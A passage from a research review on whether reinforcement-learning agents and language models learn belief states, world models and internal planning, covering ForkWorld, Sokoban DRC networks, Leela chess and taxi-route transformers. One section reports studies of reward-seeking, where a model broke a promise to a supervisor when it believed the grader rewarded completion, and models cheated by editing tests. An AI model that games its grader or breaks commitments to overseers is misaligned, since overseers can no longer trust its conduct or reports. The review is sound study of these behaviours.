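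Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will happen. The event has an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after another, and both histories end in the same observation. After either history, the better bet wins 80% of the time and the worse bet 20%, so the worse bet has a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, relative to the best success rate. An agent with the same memory in both cases will make the worse bet half the time on average, for a regret of 0.375. If such pairs make up a fifth of the evaluation, its average regret is at least 0.075. An agent with a lower average must distinguish the two histories in at least some pairs. It can still fail badly on individual bets, whereas the theorem by Richens and colleagues requires competence at every goal up to a given depth.

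Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities. An agent should bet on rain whether the chance is 70% or 90%. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the best bet on every prediction is the same. To find the probabilities, we can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the event to a 75% lottery but not to an 85% lottery, it puts the chance between 75% and 85%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect bettor's choices give the probability to within 0.05.

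The theorem doesn't require an agent to represent anything the bets don't test. If "yes" is nearly always the right answer, an agent that always bets "yes" can have low regret without remembering anything.

Nayebi also considers evaluations that switch between regimes, where the right bet in one is wrong in another. Memory must then track the current regime. Nayebi compares such lasting variables to emotions, which also affect many decisions at once, but the comparison is loose because a single stored bit can be enough to track the regime.

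### ForkWorld

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue rewards in environments with a hidden setting. Suppose every good agent reaches a certain fork, a wrong choice there loses 1 point, and the right choice depends on the setting. If an agent's return is within 0.1 points of the best possible under both settings, then, ignoring discounting, it must choose correctly at least 90% of the time under each. Anyone who could read its memory at the fork could work out its next choice, and from that guess the setting with at least 90% accuracy.

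The idea was tested in a small grid called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other going down. The agent's input includes its position and the end it has to reach, but not whether its "up" and "down" controls are swapped. It earns 1 point for reaching the correct end and nothing for reaching the wrong end or running out of time, and it loses 0.01 points for each step.

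Yamin and colleagues trained six kinds of agent to estimate action values, with eight training runs of 5,000 episodes for each kind. They then trained a *probe*, a small predictor that reads a given fact off a network's internal activity, to detect whether the controls were swapped:

| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit to the fork | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
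| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the setting | 1.00 | – | – |
| Recurrent, told the setting | 0.78 | – | – |

On the first visit, the probe did no better than chance for any agent, because nothing in the corridor depends on the setting. Once an agent had tried an arm and come back, the probe was almost always right if the agent had a memory, and still at chance if it didn't. The agents with memory therefore represented the hidden setting as soon as they had any evidence about it.

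The success rates are harder to interpret. An agent that always presses the same key from the fork onward reaches the correct end half the time, so a lack of memory alone doesn't explain a rate of 0.19. Yamin and colleagues found that the memoryless agents often dithered at the fork or went back into the corridor until time ran out. They attribute this to conflicting updates, since the same observation required opposite keys in different episodes. Difficulty inferring the setting probably explains little of the recurrent agents' failures, because a recurrent agent that was told the setting also succeeded only 78% of the time. With eight runs, the difference between 0.88 and 0.75 is about one run.

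ForkWorld also can't fully meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem compares an agent's return with the best possible return under each setting, which only an agent that already knew the setting could reliably achieve. Every ForkWorld agent has to guess on its first visit, so none can come close enough to that return for the theorem to apply. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument but doesn't directly test the theorem.

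By a second theorem, if an agent's memory is enough to predict the values of goals that each test a single step, a decoder can recover from that memory where each action leads from the agent's current position. To test this, Yamin and colleagues trained a network to predict the next position from an agent's memory and its action. At the fork, always guessing the most common result gave a 46% error rate for the recurrent agent that saw only positions, and using its memory reduced this to 17%. For the recurrent agent that also saw its actions, the error rate fell from 48% to 28%. The memoryless agent's activity didn't improve on guessing. Some error was unavoidable because the data included first visits.

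This is weaker evidence for a world model than it may seem. The decoder was trained on real transitions, so it could learn the layout of the fork from them and need the agent's memory only for the setting. The probe and the decoder both support the claim that the agents represented a hidden fact, but they don't show that the agents represented everything needed to predict the next position.

ForkWorld is also tiny. Its hidden fact is a single bit, and one key press at the fork reveals it, so the correct belief jumps from 50% straight to 0 or 100%.

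### What training keeps and what it discards

Lambrechts and colleagues studied memory in larger problems, including some where the agent never becomes certain. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate action values and repeatedly measured how much information their memories contained about the exact belief state. The networks never received the belief state as an input or a training target.

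In one task, the agent walks down a corridor of 50 squares to a junction, with treasure on one side. Only its first observation shows which side. As the networks earned higher returns, their memories contained more information about the belief state. No network earned the maximum return with less than 5 bits of this information, and the best reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.7 bits.

Only one of those bits records which side the treasure is on. The others record how far along the corridor the agent is. An agent that recognises the junction can act perfectly without knowing its position in the corridor. But with discounting, the value of the treasure depends on how far away it is, so estimating values accurately takes more memory than acting well. A reward-trained network can therefore represent more than its policy needs.

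The pattern also appeared when the agent's moves were sometimes random, and on a simulated mountain where the agent had only noisy readings of its altitude. On the mountain, the correlation between return and information was about 0.6. The correlation doesn't show that better memory caused the higher returns, because some network types may learn to remember and to earn reward more easily than others.

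Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the networks' memories gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. Even so, with four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, memory still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them. Each result is an average of four training runs.

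### Beliefs and dopamine

In the closed-bag umbrella problem, one-step TD learning failed because the agent had no record of whether it had packed the umbrella. TD errors can train a network to keep such a record if backpropagation carries them back through the network's earlier steps. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained networks this way on a task that earlier researchers had given to mice.

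The mice smelled an odour and then received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drink always came in one version of the task, but in the other it failed to come on 10% of trials, so a mouse that was still waiting couldn't be sure it would get one. If it was still waiting when half of the drinks would normally have arrived, the chance that none was coming had risen from 10% to about 18%.

Dopamine neurons behave much like a TD error, responding more strongly to more surprising rewards. When mice always received a drink, these neurons responded less to drinks that came later, which the mice had more reason to expect. When the drink sometimes failed to come, the neurons responded more to drinks that came later.

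Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 50 units to predict value in both versions, using only TD errors. The networks' errors showed the same pattern as the mice's dopamine and were nearly identical to those of a model that used exact beliefs. A linear readout of the networks' activity accounted for 61% of the variation in the exact beliefs in the first version and 67% in the second, up from 38% and 41% before training. The networks only had to output value, which is a single number, while the belief state has 25, so they had learned much more about the beliefs than their output required.

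Networks with only two units also learned the values accurately, although their activity contained much less of the belief state. The match between dopamine and exact beliefs is therefore weak evidence that brains compute exact beliefs.

Decoding beliefs from a network's activity doesn't show that training created the representation or that the network uses it. Hennig and colleagues found that some networks with random, fixed internal connections could estimate values nearly as well as the trained ones once a linear readout was trained on their activity. Their activity could also yield good estimates of the beliefs. A large random network keeps traces of its past inputs, and a readout can learn to combine them.

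Changes in activity over time distinguished the trained networks from the untrained ones more reliably. Exact beliefs take longer to settle after an odour than after a drink. Activity in every trained network also took longer to settle after an odour, unlike activity in the untrained networks.

### Maps in blind agents

Another way to test whether a memory is useful is to give it to a different agent. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) did this with agents that had to reach a given point in a simulated house. The agents sensed only their own position and heading, so they couldn't see or feel walls, and they had no component designed for mapping. They received rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

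In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time. Their routes were about 63% as efficient as the shortest possible ones. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way was only 46% as efficient, even when the direction to turn at each wall was supplied. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until memory covered about 1,000 steps.

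The agents had learned to detect collisions without a collision sensor, presumably from forward steps that didn't move them as expected. A probe of their memory was 98% accurate at classifying whether the last action had caused a collision, and still 96% accurate when it used only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

Wijmans and colleagues then placed a second blind agent at the original starting point and gave it the memory of an agent that had reached the goal. The second agent, which had learned to use such memories, took shortcuts and reached an efficiency of 85%, about the same as the best agents with cameras. It did equally well on the return trip, so the memory wasn't just a recording of the route. As a control, they led an untrained network along the same path and transplanted its memory instead. The second agent did no better with this memory than with an empty one, and scored 13 points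 higher with the trained agent's memory than with either. This control addresses the worry about untrained networks, and the experiment is better evidence than decoding alone because the memory improved another agent's actions.

A separate network could also draw rough floor plans from the agents' memories. The overlap between the predicted and the real open space averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from untrained networks. The maps were selective because the agents tended to forget detours that had led nowhere. A map of the walls contains part of what a world model needs, because it shows where a forward step will fail.

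Agents don't always develop such maps. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house, it memorised the routes and reached every goal in that house but none elsewhere. They also found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents that could see, and suspected that sight allows simpler solutions. Both results fit the idea that training produces a representation only when the agent can't easily do well without it.

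### Networks trained to predict

Networks trained to predict their next input have a different reason to track hidden states. Suppose the umbrella walk passes posters in a repeating order of red, red, blue. To predict what follows a red poster, a network must remember whether that poster was the first or second red one, while a network trained on reward can ignore the posters.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by known hidden processes. They fitted a linear map from the networks' activity to the exact belief states. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the same fractal gradually appeared in the network's activity during training. When the researchers shuffled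 the beliefs among the inputs, the map no longer recovered the fractal.

The networks also kept distinctions that they didn't need to predict the next symbol. In one process, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but both are needed to predict the third. Distances between the exact belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal states, while differences in next-symbol predictions accounted for 31%. The belief states appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activity of all the layers. The last layer alone, which produces the next-symbol prediction, didn't preserve them.

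*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) extends this work to text that resembles ordinary writing. The researchers planted an eight-state hidden variable in the text and trained a language model on that text. A linear readout of the model's activity, fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 others, recovered a noisier version of the best possible belief about the variable. A control model that had seen the eight states equally often could also estimate the current state reasonably well after reading enough text in that state, so part of the result may come from recognising a kind of text rather than learning how the hidden variable changes.

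Training a network on prediction doesn't guarantee a better memory for choosing actions, however. If the bag stayed shut and the agent never saw whether it ended up dry, remembering the umbrella wouldn't help a network that predicted only observations, but it would help a critic estimate the reward, which depends on the umbrella.

### The grader as a hidden cause of reward

When a language model learns from reward, one important hidden cause of that reward is the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. A reward-seeking model earns the same reward as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to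 the right, whether or not the coin was there.

To separate the two policies, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) changed what models believed about the grader. It trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For example, one copy's documents described a grader that prefers compact loops in Python and users who prefer ordinary ones. The other copy's documents described the reverse. If the first copy then writes compact loops 70% of the time and the second 40%, the model favours the grader's preference by 30 percentage points.

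The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so the models couldn't just imitate a described behavior. The two parties' preferences also had to conflict, because when only one party's preferences changed, models tended to assume that the others agreed.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right one. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over users, developers and a fictional EU law increased during training. Its preferences among the other three changed much less.

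In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and developers who wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
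| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them by reward on programming tasks. In one test of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the preference rose from 2 points to 15.

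These results are good evidence that training on reward can increase reward-seeking, but the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The behavioural evidence shows that the models' actions depended on their beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't locate those beliefs in the models' internal activity, as the probes did for the swapped controls in ForkWorld. Because the beliefs came from invented documents, the experiments also don't show how much the models had learned about their real graders during training.

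Højmark and colleagues cite separate evidence from Anthropic about the internals of Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented training tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

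## Do model-free agents plan and simulate?

A network can represent a wall or a swapped control without working out what will happen next. MuZero simulates because its designers gave it a search procedure. A model-free agent has no such procedure, so if it simulates, its network must have learned to do so during training. Researchers have looked for this ability mainly in puzzles and board games, where they can recognise a good plan.

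### Tests for simulation

Finding the future in a network's activity is not enough. During the umbrella walk, a probe could tell from an agent's activity that it will end dry, simply because the agent sees that it is carrying an umbrella. The agent need not have computed anything about the ending. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This suggests three tests:

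- Probes can read the agent's later actions and their effects from its activity.
- Editing that activity makes the agent carry out the edited plan.
- Extra time to compute before acting improves the agent's plans and its results.

An agent could pass the first two tests without simulating. Suppose it has memorised which move to make from every square of a maze. A probe could read the stored moves, and editing one would change the agent's route. But the edit wouldn't change the other stored moves, and more time before acting wouldn't improve them. An agent that simulates should revise the rest of its route after an edit and benefit from more time.

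### Planning in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent uses a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned from reward over 250 million steps, without being trained to predict the next board. Even so, DRC agents have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban.

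The network has three recurrent layers. To suit the puzzle, each layer's memory is a grid with the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either answer can also be "never". Probes given only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the numbers for the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

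When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed paths from boxes to targets, and these paths changed as the network computed. In one level, the network first laid out a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, which works from both ends of a problem. If each end grows by one square per tick, a box and a target ten squares apart are connected after about five ticks, instead of the ten it would take from one end.

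These examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them. The interventions provide stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. Each figure is an average over five sets of probes, tested on 200 levels:

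| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and in their examples the network filled in the rest of the plan itself. It wouldn't have done this if it were only following memorised directions.

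To test the effect of extra time, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved. This alone doesn't show that the plans got better, because any agent becomes more predictable as it settles on a decision. But extra time also lets DRC agents solve more levels. In an earlier experiment, showing the network the first board ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

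The benefit of extra time appeared at about the same point in training as the readable plans. This timing is weaker evidence that one depends on the other, because many of an agent's abilities improve together early in training.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning process in the weights of another DRC network. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. For example, a high number in a "box goes right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. The plan develops as follows:

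1. The network marks possible first moves beside the boxes and possible last moves beside the targets.
2. Weights between neighbouring squares extend each path. If a box will move right from one square, they raise the "right" channel at the next square. Other weights extend paths backwards or around corners.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
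4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The second step contains part of a world model, because the weights encode where each move takes a box. The third step tests paths against obstacles before the agent moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of plan channels doesn't explain this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3%. When the researchers removed the connections behind the fourth step, two equally good paths both stayed active. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 board.

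The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, but the channels that hold its plan don't record the number of steps. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals by reasoning internally, and say that its learned goal differs slightly from its training reward.

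This is good evidence of simulation, although the network follows only the paths of boxes and of the agent, and doesn't seem to predict complete future boards. Also, only the paths that start from boxes run forwards in time, while those that start from targets resemble the backward models that some agents use to update values. Still, the network computes the intermediate squares before it acts and its choice depends on them, as simulation would require of the corridor agent.

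### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test because a good move often depends on the opponent's reply. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a network with an explicit search, but they tested the network alone. It proposes a move after a single pass through its 15 layers.

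They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each, the player makes the first move, the opponent makes the second, and the player makes the third. They then used *activation patching*, which runs the network on two almost identical boards and copies the activity for one square from the second run into the first. If this changes the network's answer, the activity at that square mattered.

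In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding those of the first move and the altered piece, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

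Jenner and colleagues also identified a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. It is one of 4,096 entries in a single *attention head*, a component that passes information between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this entry to zero cut the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. If the third move was a rook move, for example, blocking the heads that follow rook moves from carrying information out of the rook's landing square often made the network's answer worse. This suggests that the network computes what the rook could do from that square.

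*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disrupting the later moves of one line often made the network favour the other, as we would expect if it were comparing the two lines.

But when the opponent's reply landed on a square of its own, patching that square had no significant direct effect, although probes found some information about the reply. A step-by-step simulation should use the reply to work out later moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be obvious. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Researchers also can't settle the question by giving the network extra time to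 compute, because a single pass has a fixed number of layers.

Leela also isn't a model-free agent in the sense used here. Its network learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, and those searches used the rules of chess to work out future positions. The experiments show that a network can learn to look ahead internally, but they don't show that it would have learned to do so from reward alone.

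### Plans and values that don't decide the action

Even when a network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the right move but the final layer chose another. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

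The final layers had mostly replaced sacrifices with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A failed puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead, and a network that does look ahead may not use the result to choose its move.

Something similar happens in agents built on language models. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, asked three models to navigate small grids where they could see only neighbouring squares. The researchers trained probes to rank the available moves by the remaining distance to the goal. For the smallest model, the probe found the best move in about 98% of situations, but the model chose it in only about 41%. Pushing the model's activity along the direction the probe had found barely changed its choices.

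Luo and colleagues got better results with another edit, in which they measured how the activity normally changes when the values of the moves change, and added that change. Combined with the probe, this edit raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30% on 100 new grids. Part of the gain may have come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known obstacles with the legal move the probe rated best. And because the researchers had trained the probe on correct distances, some of the information may have been in the probe rather than the model.

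*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, represents maps and plans as it crosses grids it can see in full. A nonlinear probe identified the contents of squares with about 70% accuracy. Before the model had written out any reasoning, another decoder correctly predicted its next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. But patching changed the model's actions only when the researchers patched all the layers at once. These results are evidence that the model represents short plans, but they only weakly support the claim that those plans guide its actions.

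Research on ordinary text generation makes the same distinction. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes plan information that a probe can detect from places in the network where patching changes the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, likewise count a model as planning only if the planned word causes the later output. They cite an experiment with rhyming couplets in which changing a model's planned rhyme also changed the words leading up to it.

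### Predicting well without a coherent world

Researchers have also studied whether a network that predicts well represents the world coherently. The best-known example is a network trained on sequences of Othello moves. It never saw the board, so it could only infer the position from the moves. As Arghal and colleagues recount, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that the network represented the position and that this representation affected its predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear probe could read the position.

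A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the same network relies on many rules, each covering a small part of the board. The two accounts are compatible, because enough local rules could keep track of the position. They make different predictions about unusual positions that no local rule covers, where a network with the general rule would still be right. Neither account involves simulation, since the network can track the current position without representing future ones. Zhu adds that predicting plausible sequences doesn't guarantee accurate knowledge of what actions do.

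Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for coherence directly. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but they often failed two tests of whether they had learned a coherent map. Routes that end at the same junction should allow exactly the same next turns, and routes that end at different junctions should eventually allow different ones. The map reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist, and the models performed badly when faced with unexpected detours.

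This is strong evidence that accurate predictions on familiar routes don't imply a world model. It doesn't conflict with Richens and colleagues' theorem, because the taxi models weren't competent at the wide range of goals the theorem requires. It also doesn't show what the models would have learned from reward, since they learned only to predict.

### Language models trained by reward on Sokoban

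Luo and Arghal's groups prompted existing language models, so their experiments don't isolate what training by reward adds. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) comes closer. It trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play Sokoban by reward, and compared versions that wrote different things before each action:

| Written before acting | Solved at the first attempt |
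|---|---|
| A plan | 25.6% |
| A prediction of the next state | 28.9% |
| Both | 36.3% |

The versions that wrote predictions had already practised predicting the next state, so their training was not model-free. That practice slightly lowered accuracy at first and helped only after training by reward. The results suggest that the model trained by reward alone had not learned to make full use of predictions. But they don't show whether it simulated internally, because nobody edited its internal activity or compared any internal plans with its moves.

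### Are interventions circular?

Richens and colleagues object to using interventions to prove that an agent has a world model. Researchers usually intervene by editing an agent's representation of the world, then check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. But according to the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent that responds well to enough changes of this kind must already have a causal model. Assuming that an agent will respond sensibly is therefore close to assuming that it has a world model.

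The objection is sound against an argument that assumes the sensible response, but it is much weaker against the Sokoban experiments, which measured the response. The edits could have failed, as random edits usually did and as patching a single layer did in GPT-OSS-20B.

The risk of circular reasoning is greater when an edit fails, because researchers can conclude either that the agent has no usable map or that they edited the wrong place. If they always conclude that they edited the wrong place, no experiment can count as evidence against the claim that the agent has a world model.

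Richens and colleagues also point out that a trained probe can make it unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, in the probe or in both. Taufeeque and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they read the plan directly from the network's channels. Editing the channels for the agent's own moves changed its action as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on earlier probes. They concluded that those probes had partly relied on activity that merely accompanies the plan.

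### Which claims the studies support

The studies support different claims about world models. The whole board is visible in Sokoban and chess, so experiments on these games can't test whether a network represents hidden facts.

| Study | Represents hidden facts | Knows what actions do | Simulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Not tested | Some evidence | Good evidence |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Not tested | Good evidence for part of a model | Good evidence |
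| Jenner and colleagues and Cruz, chess | Not tested | Some evidence | Some evidence, but training used search |
| Arghal and colleagues, visible grids | Not tested | Little evidence | Weak evidence |
| Luo and colleagues, partly hidden grids | Some evidence | Little evidence | Not tested |
| Othello network | Good evidence | Some evidence | Not tested |
| Vafa and colleagues, taxi routes | Incomplete at best | Evidence against a coherent model | Not tested |

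The DRC agents are therefore the clearest case of model-free training producing simulation. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network that played Sokoban. All these tasks take place on small grids, where each move affects only nearby squares and a network can build a plan one square at a time. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an environment without this structure.
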